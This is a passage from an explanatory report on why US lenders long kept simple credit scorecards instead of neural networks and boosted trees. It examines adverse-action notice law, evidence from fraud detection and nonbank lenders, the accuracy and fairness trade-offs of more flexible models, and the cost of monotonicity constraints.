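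Trinkle and Baldwin (2007) argued in *Interpretable credit model development via artificial neural networks* that neural networks were better at identifying poor risks but remained unused because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required lenders to explain their decisions. They attributed some of the industry's bad loans to this. They then tried to interpret neural networks well enough to explain refusals. They concluded that lenders could use the networks with caution, but probably would not until interpretation methods became more robust and could handle several hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the final score). These results are evidence of a technical obstacle to giving reasons, but they do not establish that lenders would have adopted neural networks without the act.

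Two years later, Hand and Yu (2009), in *Justifying adverse actions with new scorecard technologies*, called the supposed difficulty "a misunderstanding". Lenders were used to models that add up a separate contribution from each characteristic, and had come to think that only such models could yield reasons. Hand and Yu distinguished two questions that are easy to confuse:

- Which characteristics contributed most to this applicant's score?
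- Which characteristics contribute most to the model's overall performance?

Suppose that 1% of applicants have a bankruptcy on file. Removing bankruptcy from the model would hardly change the AUC, since the other 99% would keep their scores, yet it could be the main reason for refusing almost everyone in that 1%. Card utilisation might contribute more than anything else to the model's performance and still be irrelevant to the refusal of someone with no card debt. The notice duty concerns only why an applicant was refused. Hand and Yu proposed ways to determine both this and how much each characteristic contributes to the model's performance, and applied them to real credit card data with a range of models.

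The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Hand and Yu are right that a lender can calculate which inputs moved a neural network's score, and Regulation B doesn't limit reasons to models that add up points. Trinkle and Baldwin worried about whether the answer would be reliable, and a method can produce an inaccurate list of factors. A misunderstanding can also deter a lender as effectively as a real obstacle if the lender's lawyers share it.

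Software for attaching reasons to neural network scores existed well before either paper. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes Reason Reporter, a tool for the company's card fraud system. FICO filed a patent on the tool in 1996. The method sorts past transactions into bins by each input, such as the number of purchases in the last hour, and records the typical scores in each bin. When a new transaction scores high, the tool reports as reasons the inputs for which past transactions in the same bin typically had similar scores. For example, if the new transaction scored 900 and past transactions with as many recent purchases typically scored 880, the number of purchases would be a likely reason.

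The tool was meant for fraud investigators, who can check a doubtful reason against the transaction record. A lender sending a refusal notice needs more assurance that the reasons are accurate. FICO later compared Reason Reporter with LIME, a newer post hoc explanation method that alters a case slightly and measures how the score changes. The two methods gave the same top three reasons in only 11% of the high-scoring cases. The company blamed LIME, which had cited PIN failures as the reason for one score when there had been none. A cautious compliance lawyer might still be troubled that two respectable methods disagreed so often.

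Lenders say that doubts about how to comply with the notice duty have shaped their use of machine learning and sometimes discouraged it. They told this to the nonprofit research organisation FinRegLab, which also interviewed regulators, technology companies and consumer advocates for *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021). The report also cites a 2019 survey by the consultancy Aite Group, in which executives ranked explaining a model's results, particularly refusals, as the most significant challenge in using machine learning for credit decisions. Executives may overstate regulatory obstacles, especially to people who advise regulators, but they are unlikely to have invented the concern.

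### Reasons to keep a scorecard without any law

Lenders would have had much less reason to switch if flexible models predicted defaults only slightly better. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, argued that this was true of most classification problems, and that the small advantage often vanished in practice. Part of his argument concerns diminishing returns from extra inputs. Suppose that every input has a correlation of τ with the outcome, and that any two inputs have a correlation of ρ with each other. The share of the variation in the outcome that d inputs can explain is then:

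share explained = dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If both correlations are 0.5, one input explains 25% of the variation, 12 inputs explain 46%, and 150 inputs explain just under 50%. The later inputs add little because they largely repeat the earlier ones. This is a simplified case with a continuous outcome, but credit files do contain a lot of repetition, since someone in financial trouble tends to have missed payments, high balances and recent applications together. The argument is weaker for new kinds of data, such as bank account transactions, that may not repeat what is in the credit file.

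Hand also argued that simple model forms capture most of what can be predicted. He took ten standard data sets, none of them about lending, and compared the best published result on each with that of linear discriminant analysis, an early method that, like a scorecard, uses a weighted sum. The simple method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. These percentages can hide large differences in error rates, though. On one data set, the simple method achieved 91% of that improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% against 1.4%). Friedman (2006) replied in *Comment* that methods can be overhyped and still represent important progress, and Hand (2006) agreed in *Rejoinder* that there had been substantial advances.

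The part of Hand's argument that best fits lending is about population drift, the gradual change in who applies for loans and how they behave. He used records of two-year personal loans that a major UK bank made between 1993 and 1997. He fitted a linear model and a decision tree to half of the first 5,000 customers, then tested both on other customers, up to the 60,000th. The tree was better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not be sure that a loan was good until its two years were up. By the time it knew the outcomes for the first 5,000 customers, it would have been dealing with roughly the 40,000th, so it would have started using the tree just as the tree's advantage was disappearing.

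This is a neat demonstration, but it involves one bank and a single tree fitted to 2,500 loans. Large lenders can fit boosted trees to far more records. Lenders have since told FinRegLab that boosted trees perform up to 15–20% better than traditional regression, even with monotonicity constraints, which let predicted risk move in only one direction as a given input rises. If those figures are even roughly right, Hand's argument explains lenders' choices in the 1990s better than their choices in the 2020s.

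Practitioners had reached similar conclusions from experience. In *Comment*, a response to Hand, the Melbourne credit scoring specialist Gayler (2006) wrote that the oldest data behind a model was commonly three years old when the lender started using it, and that the lender might then keep using it for another three years or more. Developers therefore preferred patterns they expected to last, and believed that the effects of single characteristics were more stable than those of combinations. They could add a combination by hand if they had reason to trust it, which narrowed the gap between a regression and a more flexible model. Gayler also mentioned a legal reason. Developers had to justify each input "operationally and legally", and found this harder when an input was useful only in combination with others.

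Gayler also argued that the rewards for better predictions were so large that if one lender adopted a better technique, its competitors would have to follow. Lenders kept ignoring the new techniques that academics proposed, so Gayler concluded that simple models probably had a practical advantage. But this argument assumes that at least one lender is free to adopt a better technique first. If a law deterred every lender in a market equally, they would all ignore better techniques, as Gayler observed, even if simple models had no practical advantage.

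Old computer systems and a shortage of staff also held lenders back. A lender may have to rebuild the platform that processes its applications to use a new kind of model, which makes sense only if a small gain in accuracy applies to a great many loans. In a 2020 survey of 175 lenders cited by FinRegLab, about 20% had no in-house staff for credit modelling, and only 16% of the large institutions had four or more full-time modellers. A bank with two modellers has little capacity to develop and maintain a neural network, whatever the law requires.

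Mortgage lenders also kept scorecards because many of them sell their loans and need a measure of risk that the buyers accept. In 1995, the government-sponsored companies that buy US mortgages adopted FICO scores, and the scores then became part of automated underwriting throughout the industry, according to Poon. A lender could still use a better model of its own, but that would not change how the buyer assessed the loan. Lenders also use FICO and its competitor VantageScore as common benchmarks when they monitor their loans or bundle them into securities. FinRegLab estimated that by 2021 lenders used such third-party scores in more than 90% of mortgages, credit cards and car loans, though often as one input among several.

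### Comparisons that separate the causes

These explanations all predict that US banks would keep their scorecards, so we cannot tell them apart from evidence on US bank lending alone. Decisions where some of the causes were absent help.

| Decisions | US notice duty | US bank supervision | Time until the outcome is known | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications at US banks | Yes | Yes | A year or more | Mostly simple; machine learning at an early stage in 2021 |
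| Card fraud checks at US banks | No | Yes | Often days | Neural networks from the early 1990s |
| Loan applications at US nonbank lenders | Yes | No | A year or more | Machine learning more widely established than at banks by 2021 |
| Loan applications in Australia | No | No | A year or more | Simple regression common in 2006; a neural network credit score since |

The same banks that scored applicants with simple models quickly bought neural networks to detect card fraud. American Banker's 1993 article *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* describes Mellon Bank's experience. The bank's old system flagged up to 1,000 transactions a day, and about 150 daily calls to customers turned up one fraud a week. With a neural network, it flagged about 400 accounts a day, made 120 calls and caught four frauds a day. A rival product, Falcon, had come out in 1992 and was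 already checking close to 25 million accounts for nine major clients. It cost between $250,000 and $2 million and typically paid for itself within a year. A few years later, American Banker's *Card Briefs* reported that Falcon's users included most of the 50 largest US card issuers. Falcon now covers more than 4 billion cards worldwide, according to FICO's *Fraud Prevention*.

Banks did not have to explain these decisions to customers. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, refusing a card transaction at the till because the circumstances suggest fraud is not an adverse action, so the bank owes no notice. Otherwise, these were much the same organisations that used scorecards for lending, with the same managers and supervisors. Their enthusiasm for Falcon shows that they were not too conservative to use a neural network, and that examiners would tolerate one in at least some parts of a bank.

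The missing notice duty may not explain the whole difference, because fraud detection differs from lending in other ways. A bank can find out whether a transaction was fraudulent by calling the customer, but it may wait two years to learn whether a loan was good. It can therefore refit its fraud model before the population changes much, so the contrast fits both Hand's argument and the legal explanation. Mistakes also do less harm in fraud detection, since a false alarm may lead only to a call. And Mellon's old system was a set of crude rules, such as flagging any account with more than four transactions in a day. Replacing those rules may have brought a much larger gain than replacing a good scorecard would.

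Nonbank lenders are a better test of the notice duty, because they make the same kind of decision as banks and must give applicants the same reasons. In 2021, FinRegLab found that machine learning was generally more common among them than among banks. The online lender Upstart's models used 23 variables in 2014 and more than 1,000 by the end of 2020. Online lenders and other financial technology firms made 49% of unsecured personal loans in 2019, double their share four years earlier. The notice duty evidently did not prevent lenders from using complex models by then. It may still have prevented them in the 1990s, when methods for extracting reasons from such models were less developed.

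This comparison suggests that supervision mattered more than the notice duty in recent years, although it cannot isolate the effect of supervision either. FinRegLab says the lack of bank-like model risk requirements and less consistent examination encouraged nonbanks, but so did newer computer platforms, digital business models and investors who wanted to fund new technology. An online lender founded in 2012, for example, had no old scorecard system to replace. Model risk guidance also seems unlikely to explain much of the earlier history, since supervisors issued the detailed version only in 2011, almost twenty years after Falcon.

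Some lenders, both banks and nonbanks, use machine learning to develop their models but not to make lending decisions. They run it on large data sets to find useful variables and combinations, then put these into an ordinary logistic regression. According to FinRegLab, this gives lenders some of the benefit of machine learning while avoiding the cost of a new platform and some of the regulatory risk. One would expect this practice if the rules affected the final model more than the research behind it, but an unregulated lender with an old platform would also have reason to adopt it.

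The strongest evidence against the legal explanation comes from comparing American lenders with those abroad. Regulation B does not apply in Australia, yet Gayler found credit scoring there as "old-fashioned" as American writers found it in the United States. However, he was describing the field as a whole and did not report separate figures for Australian lenders. Other countries, including some in Europe, also have their own disclosure rules, so none of them shows how lenders would behave with no duty to explain. Australia's later history is also similar to that of the United States. The credit bureau Equifax now sells an Australian credit score that runs on a neural network, and Equifax's *Explainable AI for Credit Scoring* promotes it partly as a way for lenders to explain their decisions better. If Australian lenders kept simple models for about as long as American ones, something other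 than US law probably caused much of the delay.

### How far lenders have moved

Available surveys mostly count firms that use AI somewhere in lending, which is much easier than using machine learning to decide who gets a loan. In an Aite Group survey published in 2021, 45% of consumer lending executives said their institution used AI for originations, which also included streamlining data entry. In a 2020 survey, 88% of lenders planned to increase their investment in AI for credit risk. FinRegLab cited both figures but concluded from its own interviews that using machine learning to make credit decisions was still at an early stage. The practice was most advanced in credit cards and unsecured personal loans. The largest banks were building their own models, while most mid-size and smaller banks were still considering whether the benefits justified the cost.

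Banks had moved further by April 2026, but were still adapting. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) came out of discussions with a group of banks convened under an OCC programme. It reports that "a number of banks" have begun to adjust their modelling and compliance practices to use machine learning. It attributes slower progress in lending than in fraud detection to "a mix of regulatory and technical considerations", and finds that banks, lenders' staff and regulators still vary widely in their familiarity with the models. These views come from institutions with direct experience, though the large banks involved also have an interest in easier rules.

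The law therefore seems more likely to have delayed banks in moving beyond scorecards than to have stopped them. Its effect is clearest after about 2011, when nonbanks with the same notice duty moved ahead. The law plausibly had an effect in the 1990s and early 2000s too, but this is unproven. Even without a notice duty, a bank had little reason to buy a neural network if it believed the network would be only slightly better and would lose its advantage within two years.

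Credit limit increases could be a cleaner test than fraud detection. Card lenders often raise customers' limits without being asked, and FinRegLab points out that the notice duty doesn't cover these increases. The lender still uses similar data to predict whether a borrower will repay, and waits about as long to find out. If banks adopted complex models for these increases well before they used them on applications, neither drift nor old computer systems would easily explain the difference, and the case that the notice duty kept lenders on scorecards would be much stronger.

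## How much accuracy do scorecards give up?

In three large comparisons on real loans, boosted trees had an AUC about 0.015 to 0.03 higher than a scorecard or logistic regression. This means they rated the defaulter as riskier in about 1.5 to 3 more of every 100 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer. At the same approval rate, that could mean 8% to 15% fewer defaults. The need for an understandable model doesn't account for the whole gap, because in two of the comparisons the boosted trees also had more information.

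### Three reasons a new model predicts better

A lender that replaces its scorecard often changes several things at once. Suppose the old card has 12 characteristics, all from the credit file. The new model could improve on it in three ways:

- **A more flexible form.** The model uses the same 12 characteristics but lets the effect of each depend on the others.
- **More inputs.** The model uses 150 characteristics from the same credit file.
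- **New kinds of data.** The model also uses records from outside the credit file, such as income and overdrafts from a bank account.

Only the accuracy gained from flexibility is clearly lost by requiring a legible model. A lender can include overdrafts in a scorecard as easily as missed payments, and anyone could still add up the points. Extra characteristics from the credit file are less clear-cut. A scorecard could include 150 of them, but few people could keep them all in mind, so a strict legibility requirement might also limit the number of inputs.

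Some of the best-known estimates do not separate these gains. In *Consumer Credit-Risk Models via Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Khandani, Kim and Lo (2010) combined account transactions with credit bureau data for customers of a large bank between 2005 and 2009. They estimated that cutting the credit lines of cardholders their model predicted would fall behind would have saved the bank 6% to 25% of total losses. That figure measures the savings from acting on forecasts that used both transaction data and credit files, not how much worse a scorecard with the same data would have done.

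Lessmann and colleagues (2015) compared methods more directly in *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, testing 41 of them on eight credit data sets. Several predicted default better than logistic regression, and combinations of different kinds of model did especially well. This was good evidence of a gap in accuracy, but lenders also need to know how large the gap is on their own loans and whether it lasts.

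### Three comparisons on real loans

Three later studies used much larger samples. Biecek, Chlebus and colleagues studied customers of Polish online lenders (*Enabling Machine Learning Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, 2021). Rida tried to beat the model an unnamed bank used for car loans (*Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring*, 2019). Zhao and Cochran used a sample of Americans who had opened new credit accounts of many kinds (*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, FinRegLab, 2025).

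| Study | Records | Test loans | AUC of scorecard or regression | AUC of boosted trees | Same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biecek and colleagues | Over 5 million | The three months after the training period | 0.82 | 0.835 | Yes |
| Rida | Roughly 430,000 | A separate period | 0.77 | 0.80 | No |
| Zhao and Cochran | 424,546 | Every fourth month of the same year | 0.865 | 0.883 | No |

The Polish study comes closest to isolating the gain from flexibility. Biecek and colleagues began with 1,729 variables from the Polish Credit Bureau, narrowed them to 63, and gave the same 63 to every model. They reported the Gini coefficient, which is AUC on a different scale:

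Gini = 2 × AUC − 1

Logistic regression on weights of evidence, the method behind most scorecards, had a Gini of 0.64 on the last three months of loans, and the best boosted-tree model had a Gini of 0.67. These figures convert to the AUCs of 0.82 and 0.835 in the table.

Even this comparison was not entirely fair, because the researchers used a boosted-tree method to choose the 63 inputs, which may have favoured variables that suit trees. On the other hand, 63 inputs is about four times as many as the 16 on Bücker and colleagues' scorecard, so a lender that insisted on a short scorecard would probably give up more accuracy. Flexible models are also not always more accurate. A second boosted-tree model in the study, which took 12 seconds to train instead of 30 minutes, had a Gini of only 0.61 on the later loans, lower than the regression's.

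Rida found the largest gap, but it is the hardest to interpret. The bank scored car loan applicants with a 13-variable model built by a credit bureau. Rida counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind within 18 months. The final boosted-tree model used the bureau's 13 variables plus others that had proved useful, so some of its gain came from the added variables. Some may also have come from newer data, since Rida compared a newly fitted model with one already in use. Rida reported that boosted trees using only the original 13 variables still outperformed the bank's model, which suggests that flexibility accounted for some of the gain.

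Rida then compared the fifth of applicants that each model ranked as riskiest, a group of 85,967 people in each case. The bank's model put 4,748 future defaulters in that group, and the boosted trees put 5,157. If the bank had refused everyone in the riskiest fifth, switching to boosted trees would have led it to refuse 409 more defaulters and 409 fewer repayers, changing the decision for at least 818 people. The true number is probably much higher, because the bank could refuse the same number of defaulters under two models without refusing the same individuals.

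### What cash-flow data added

Zhao and Cochran come closest to separating the value of new data from the value of a new model. They matched credit bureau files with bank account records for people who opened credit accounts between April 2018 and March 2019. A default meant a serious failure to pay within 12 months, such as falling 90 days behind, and 2.25% of the sample defaulted. They built a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model with credit bureau data alone, then rebuilt both with cash-flow data added. They tested the models on 107,789 borrowers they had set aside.

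| AUC | Credit file only | Credit file and cash-flow data |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8653 | 0.8682 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8831 | 0.8854 |

Changing the model raised AUC by about 0.017 to 0.018, while adding cash-flow data raised it by 0.002 to 0.003. Cash-flow data would probably help more with people who have little or no credit history, but the sample contained few of them because everyone in it already had a credit account and a bank account.

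The gain from changing the model still reflects both greater flexibility and extra inputs. In their technical appendix, Zhao and Cochran explain that they cut each regression down to a small set of inputs but let the boosted trees choose from nearly everything in the data. Removing even the least useful inputs generally made the boosted trees worse at predicting new cases, so the extra inputs evidently helped. The regression was also not a conventional scorecard. The researchers did not divide the inputs into bands, to avoid losing detail from a fairly small sample. They did fit separate regressions for five groups of borrowers, such as people with a past bankruptcy, which let the same input count differently in each group.

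The regression was still a reasonable benchmark. A commercial credit score had an AUC of 0.8662 on the same borrowers, almost identical to that of the researchers' regression. But the score's developers had built it on data from an earlier period, so a scoring company that refitted its model to the researchers' data might have done somewhat better and narrowed the gap.

The boosted trees' advantage seems to have come largely from the details of the credit file. When the researchers replaced the file with the commercial score and combined it with cash-flow data, the regression's AUC was 0.8704 and the boosted trees' was 0.8723. That difference of 0.0019 is far smaller than the gap with the detailed file. A lender that buys a credit score and adds a few facts of its own may therefore lose very little accuracy by using a simple model, at least until it also buys the underlying data.

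### From AUC to defaults and dollars

The same accuracy gap can look small or large depending on how it is expressed. Raising the AUC from 0.8653 to 0.8831 is an increase of only 2%, but it removes 13% of the distance between the regression and a perfect ranking. A lender can't work out from either percentage how many bad loans it would avoid.

Zhao and Cochran simulated this for lenders with three different limits on the predicted risk they would accept. They weighted their results to match the credit scores of people opening new accounts nationally. The table shows the results for models that used only the credit file.

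| Highest risk accepted | Applicants approved: regression | Applicants approved: boosted trees | Defaulters approved: regression | Defaulters approved: boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 12.4% | 11.2% |
| 5% | 74.9% | 76.0% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| 7% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 31.8% | 27.2% |

At the 7% limit, the two models approved almost the same share of applicants, but the boosted trees approved nearly 15% fewer applicants who later defaulted. Lenders who told FinRegLab that boosted trees performed up to 15–20% better may have been using a measure like this, which would make their claim compatible with an AUC only 2% higher.

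A hypothetical lender shows what the gap might be worth. It receives 100,000 applications and approves 70% of them. With its scorecard, 5.0% of approved borrowers default, and with a more flexible model, 4.6% do:

defaults with the scorecard = 70,000 × 5.0% = 3,500

defaults with the flexible model = 70,000 × 4.6% = 3,220

If each default costs $6,000, the 280 avoided defaults save $1.68 million, or $24 per approved loan. The lender also earns interest from the 280 repayers who take the defaulters' places.

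A fall from 5.0% to 4.6% is about what the Polish results would imply under a standard simplification. Suppose that the risk scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.82 corresponds to a d of 1.29, and an AUC of 0.835 to a d of 1.38. If 12.6% of applicants would default when given a loan, a lender that approves the safest 70% lends to about 28% of those defaulters at the lower AUC and 25.5% at the higher one. The default rate among approved borrowers falls from 5.0% to 4.6%. This is only a rough conversion, because real scores do not follow bell curves exactly and the benefit depends on where a lender sets its cutoff.

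The lender could instead use the better model to make more loans. Under the same assumptions, it could approve about 73,300 applicants and keep its default rate at 5.0%. About 14% of the additional borrowers would default, so the extra loans would be profitable only if interest from the rest covered those losses.

The savings depend heavily on how many applications a lender receives. A lender with 5,000 applications a year and the same rates would avoid 14 defaults and save $84,000, which might not pay for one more modeller.

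### Who gains and who loses

The lender keeps part of the gain, and some applicants benefit too. Some people who would repay get loans that the scorecard would have refused them. Others who would repay are refused loans that the scorecard would have approved, because the new model makes different mistakes. People who would default lose access to credit when they are refused, but they may avoid debt collection and further damage to their credit records.

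Zhao and Cochran compared approval rates across several groups. The figures below are again for models that used only the credit file, with the regression's approval rate first and the boosted trees' second. A payment at least 60 days late counts as a serious delinquency, as does a worse event such as a bankruptcy.

| Group | 3% risk limit | 7% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recent serious delinquency | 8.5% → 13.1% | 31.7% → 34.9% |
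| Older serious delinquency | 48.2% → 54.6% | 78.3% → 77.5% |
| No serious delinquency | 90.8% → 90.7% | 97.3% → 97.1% |
| Low to moderate income | 40.3% → 43.0% | 62.3% → 61.4% |
| Black or Hispanic | 56.7% → 60.2% | 76.4% → 76.3% |
| White | 69.0% → 71.5% | 83.8% → 84.0% |

People with damaged credit records gained most when a cautious lender switched to boosted trees. A regression with few inputs may score many of them alike, while boosted trees can pick out those who have recovered. At the 7% limit, the regression already approved most people with older delinquencies, and the switch mainly led to more defaulters being rejected. The boosted trees approved 36% of the defaulters in that group, while the regression approved 45%.

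The effect on racial inequality also depended on the lender's limit. The gap in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants narrowed from 12.3 to 11.3 percentage points at the 3% limit, but widened from 7.4 to 7.8 points at the 7% limit. The boosted trees improved AUC by 0.025 for Black and Hispanic borrowers and by 0.015 for white borrowers. The credit bureau inferred borrowers' race, so these figures are less certain than those for the whole sample.

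Approval rates also don't show how much borrowers pay. Suppose a scorecard gives two applicants a 5% risk of default, and a more flexible model gives one of them 3% and the other 7%. A lender that approves both but sets interest rates by risk would charge the first less and the second more. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster et al., 2022) studied this effect in mortgages, using traditional inputs such as income, credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. According to Zhao and Cochran's summary, the more flexible models modestly raised acceptance rates for every group, with larger gains for Black borrowers. But Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to receive much lower risk estimates, so the differences in interest rates between groups grew.

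Other researchers have reached different conclusions about who benefits. According to Zhao and Cochran, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found that machine learning gave young people, people on low incomes and most minority borrowers more favourable risk assessments than a commercial credit score did. Blattner and Nelson (2024) found that boosted trees brought only modest improvements and did not close the gap in accuracy between groups. They attributed much of that gap to sparse and unreliable credit records for low-income and minority borrowers. If they are right, these borrowers would gain more from better data than from a more flexible model, and a lender could use better data in a scorecard too.

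### Why public data sets can mislead

Academic comparisons often use small public data sets, which can make the accuracy gap look smaller than it would be for a large lender. Bücker and colleagues found that their scorecard predicted almost as well as complex models on FICO's home-equity data, and that the best model was a logistic regression with smooth curves in place of straight lines. They suggested that the data's simple structure and their careful preparation had helped the scorecard. The data also included an external risk estimate, which was the most important input to their boosted-tree model. Like the credit score in Zhao and Cochran's study, this estimate may have already summarised much of what a flexible model could have found.

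The test was also too small to measure the gap in accuracy precisely. It involved 2,615 people, so each model's AUC has a standard error of almost 0.01. Testing both models on the same people makes the comparison more precise, but a true gap of 0.015 could still look considerably smaller or larger by chance.

Researchers can instead exaggerate the gap by testing models only on loans from the same period as the training data. In the Polish study, a random forest, which averages many separate decision trees, had a Gini of 0.76 on held-out loans from the training period, while the weight-of-evidence regression had 0.65. On loans from the following three months, the forest fell to 0.67 and the regression to 0.64, so the forest's lead shrank from 0.11 to 0.03. Hand found a similar problem in British personal loans, but with a few thousand records where the Polish study had millions. Zhao and Cochran's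 test months were scattered through the same year as their training months, so their study cannot show how much of the boosted trees' lead would last on later loans.

In the most recent large benchmark, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 methods on 14 data sets of loan defaults, which ranged from 1,000 to more than 500,000 records. The methods included a new type of model, the tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge number of tables, most of them artificial. In each table, the network learns to predict hidden outcomes from the rows whose outcomes are shown. A lender then supplies a table of its past loans and new applicants, and the network predicts whether the applicants will default, without further training.

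Two of these models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, ahead of methods such as boosted trees. Their advantage was largest when data were scarce or defaults were rare. Small lenders and new loan products often have these problems, and Hand's argument for simple models seemed strongest there. If the results hold up in practice, the accuracy lost by using a scorecard could grow most for lenders that previously had the least to gain from a complex model. A foundation model is also harder to inspect than boosted trees, because a prediction can depend on every past loan in the table and on a network the lender did not train.

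These benchmark loans still differ from many live portfolios. Their default rates ranged from 6.7% to 40% and averaged about 22%, compared with 2.25% in Zhao and Cochran's sample. A lender with 10,000 past loans would have 2,200 defaults to learn from at a 22% default rate, but only 225 at 2.25%. Boosted trees need many examples to find reliable combinations of characteristics, so their lead on public data may be larger than a small, cautious lender could achieve. Banks may also restrict their models more than researchers do, for example by using fewer inputs or adding monotonicity constraints.

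Comparisons on live portfolios have a further problem, because lenders only learn what happens to the people they approve. If a bank has already refused the applicants its scorecard ranked worst, a test on its past loans leaves out many of the cases the scorecard got right. This lowers the scorecard's AUC and can make a new model look better by comparison. The test also leaves out creditworthy people the scorecard wrongly refused, who are among those a better model might help most. A bank could measure both effects by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, but it would have to bear the losses from the extra defaults.

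## Can an understandable model recover the lost accuracy?

A lender can often recover most of the accuracy if it only needs to know which way each input moves the predicted risk. On large data sets, boosted trees predict almost as well when each input is constrained to move the risk in only one direction. The evidence is more mixed for models that a person can follow, because they limit how inputs combine, and boosted trees get some of their accuracy from those combinations.

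### Fixing the direction of each input

Lenders can fix these directions with monotonicity constraints. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, a manual page for a popular free program that builds boosted trees, defines an increasing constraint as:

f(…, x, …) ≤ f(…, x′, …) whenever x ≤ x′

If two applicants differ only in their missed payments, the one with more of them can never get the lower predicted risk. The size of the difference in predicted risk can still depend on everything else in their files.

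The software enforces the constraint while it builds each tree. Suppose that risk may only rise with card utilisation:

1. The program considers splitting a group of applicants at a utilisation of 50% and calculates a value for each side. If the high-utilisation side would get the lower value, the program rejects the split.
2. If it accepts the split, it sets a boundary halfway between the two values. No later value on the low side may be above the boundary, and none on the high side may be below it.
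3. When it divides either side further, by any input, it moves any value that breaks a bound back to that bound.

Crossing 50% can then never lower an applicant's value in that tree. The model adds up hundreds of trees that all meet this condition, so the total meets it too.

The boundary can be stricter than necessary. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) gives an abstract example, restated here for lending. A tree splits applicants by utilisation and gives the low side 0.3 and the high side 0.6, so the boundary is 0.45. It then splits the high side by length of credit history, giving 0.5 to long histories and 0.8 to short ones. When it splits the low side the same way, the data support 0.7 for short histories, which would respect the constraint because applicants with short histories and high utilisation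 have 0.8. The program still cuts the 0.7 to 0.45, because it set the boundary before it separated long histories from short ones.

Later trees can make up some of the shortfall. Auguste and colleagues also devised a slower method that keeps the 0.7. But on census records of about 49,000 people, their best method reduced the fully trained model's prediction error by only about 0.1%, so the cruder boundary seems to do little harm.

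A constraint can remove real patterns as well as noise. The XGBoost manual shows this with simulated data in which the outcome generally rises with an input but also goes up and down in waves. The constrained model keeps the trend but loses the waves, even though they are real. A credit modeller who uses constraints assumes that most such dips are noise. With a constraint, the hypothetical bank's boosted trees could no longer give people with three missed payments a slightly lower risk than people with two.

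### What the constraint costs

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured the loss of accuracy on five public data sets with three boosted-tree programs:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

For each combination, Koklev tuned a constrained and an unconstrained model over the same range of settings and tested both on the same held-out cases. Koklev then redrew the test cases at random 1,000 times and scored both models on each draw, to see how much of the difference could be due to chance. A negative difference in the table means the constrained model did better.

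| Data set | Records | Inputs constrained | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German consumer credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 1.1% | 0.2% | −0.5% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Lending Club (online personal loans) | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

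The German test involved only 300 people, so its results are too uncertain to show any loss or gain in accuracy. The losses on the Polish and Taiwanese data are all distinguishable from zero.

These losses are percentages of the AUC, so even small ones can matter. Boosted trees gained 0.015 in AUC among Polish online borrowers. A loss of 0.2% would erase about a ninth of that gain, and a loss of 2% would erase all of it.

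Constraints reduced accuracy very little on the two large data sets, but those data sets also had very few inputs, so the result may not hold for every large lender. Koklev suspects that the number of constraints relative to the number of records matters more than size alone. Five data sets are too few to settle this, and none of them resembles the data of a bank with a million accounts and 150 inputs, most of them constrained. The Lending Club result is still encouraging, because Koklev trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the loss of accuracy was small even for later borrowers.

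Predicted probabilities can also become less accurate without much change in AUC. On the Polish bankruptcy data, the constraints raised the Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes, by about 13%. A lender that sets interest rates by predicted risk would care more about that increase than about a 2% fall in AUC. On the other four data sets, the Brier score rose by less than 1% on average.

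Koklev also reversed every constraint, for example by requiring risk to rise with income. The average loss of accuracy with XGBoost rose from 0.9% to 8.6%, and on Give Me Some Credit it reached 21.2%. So the constraints do change the models, and most of the original directions were sensible, but some are debatable. On the Taiwanese data, Koklev originally required risk to rise with the customer's credit limit, although lenders usually give higher limits to customers they trust. That choice may explain some of the accuracy lost there.

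### What a known direction leaves unexplained

A constraint on direction reduces accuracy only slightly, partly because it restricts the model so little. Suppose two models each use only missed payments and card utilisation, and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%.

| Applicant's record | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5% | 5% |
| Missed payment only | 20% | 5% |
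| High utilisation only | 20% | 5% |
| Both problems | 20% | 20% |

Both models satisfy the constraints, since neither problem lowers the risk. Each would refuse an applicant who has both problems, and the lender could give the same two reasons under either model. But paying down the card would make the applicant qualify only under model B. Someone who knew only the direction in which each problem moves the risk could not tell the two models apart.

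Knowing the directions still lets validators be certain that no applicant is refused for having too few missed payments, without testing every combination of inputs. An applicant who reduces utilisation and changes nothing else cannot end up with a higher predicted risk. But inputs often change together. Opening a second card lowers utilisation, but it also adds an inquiry and reduces the average age of the applicant's accounts, so the predicted risk could rise or fall.

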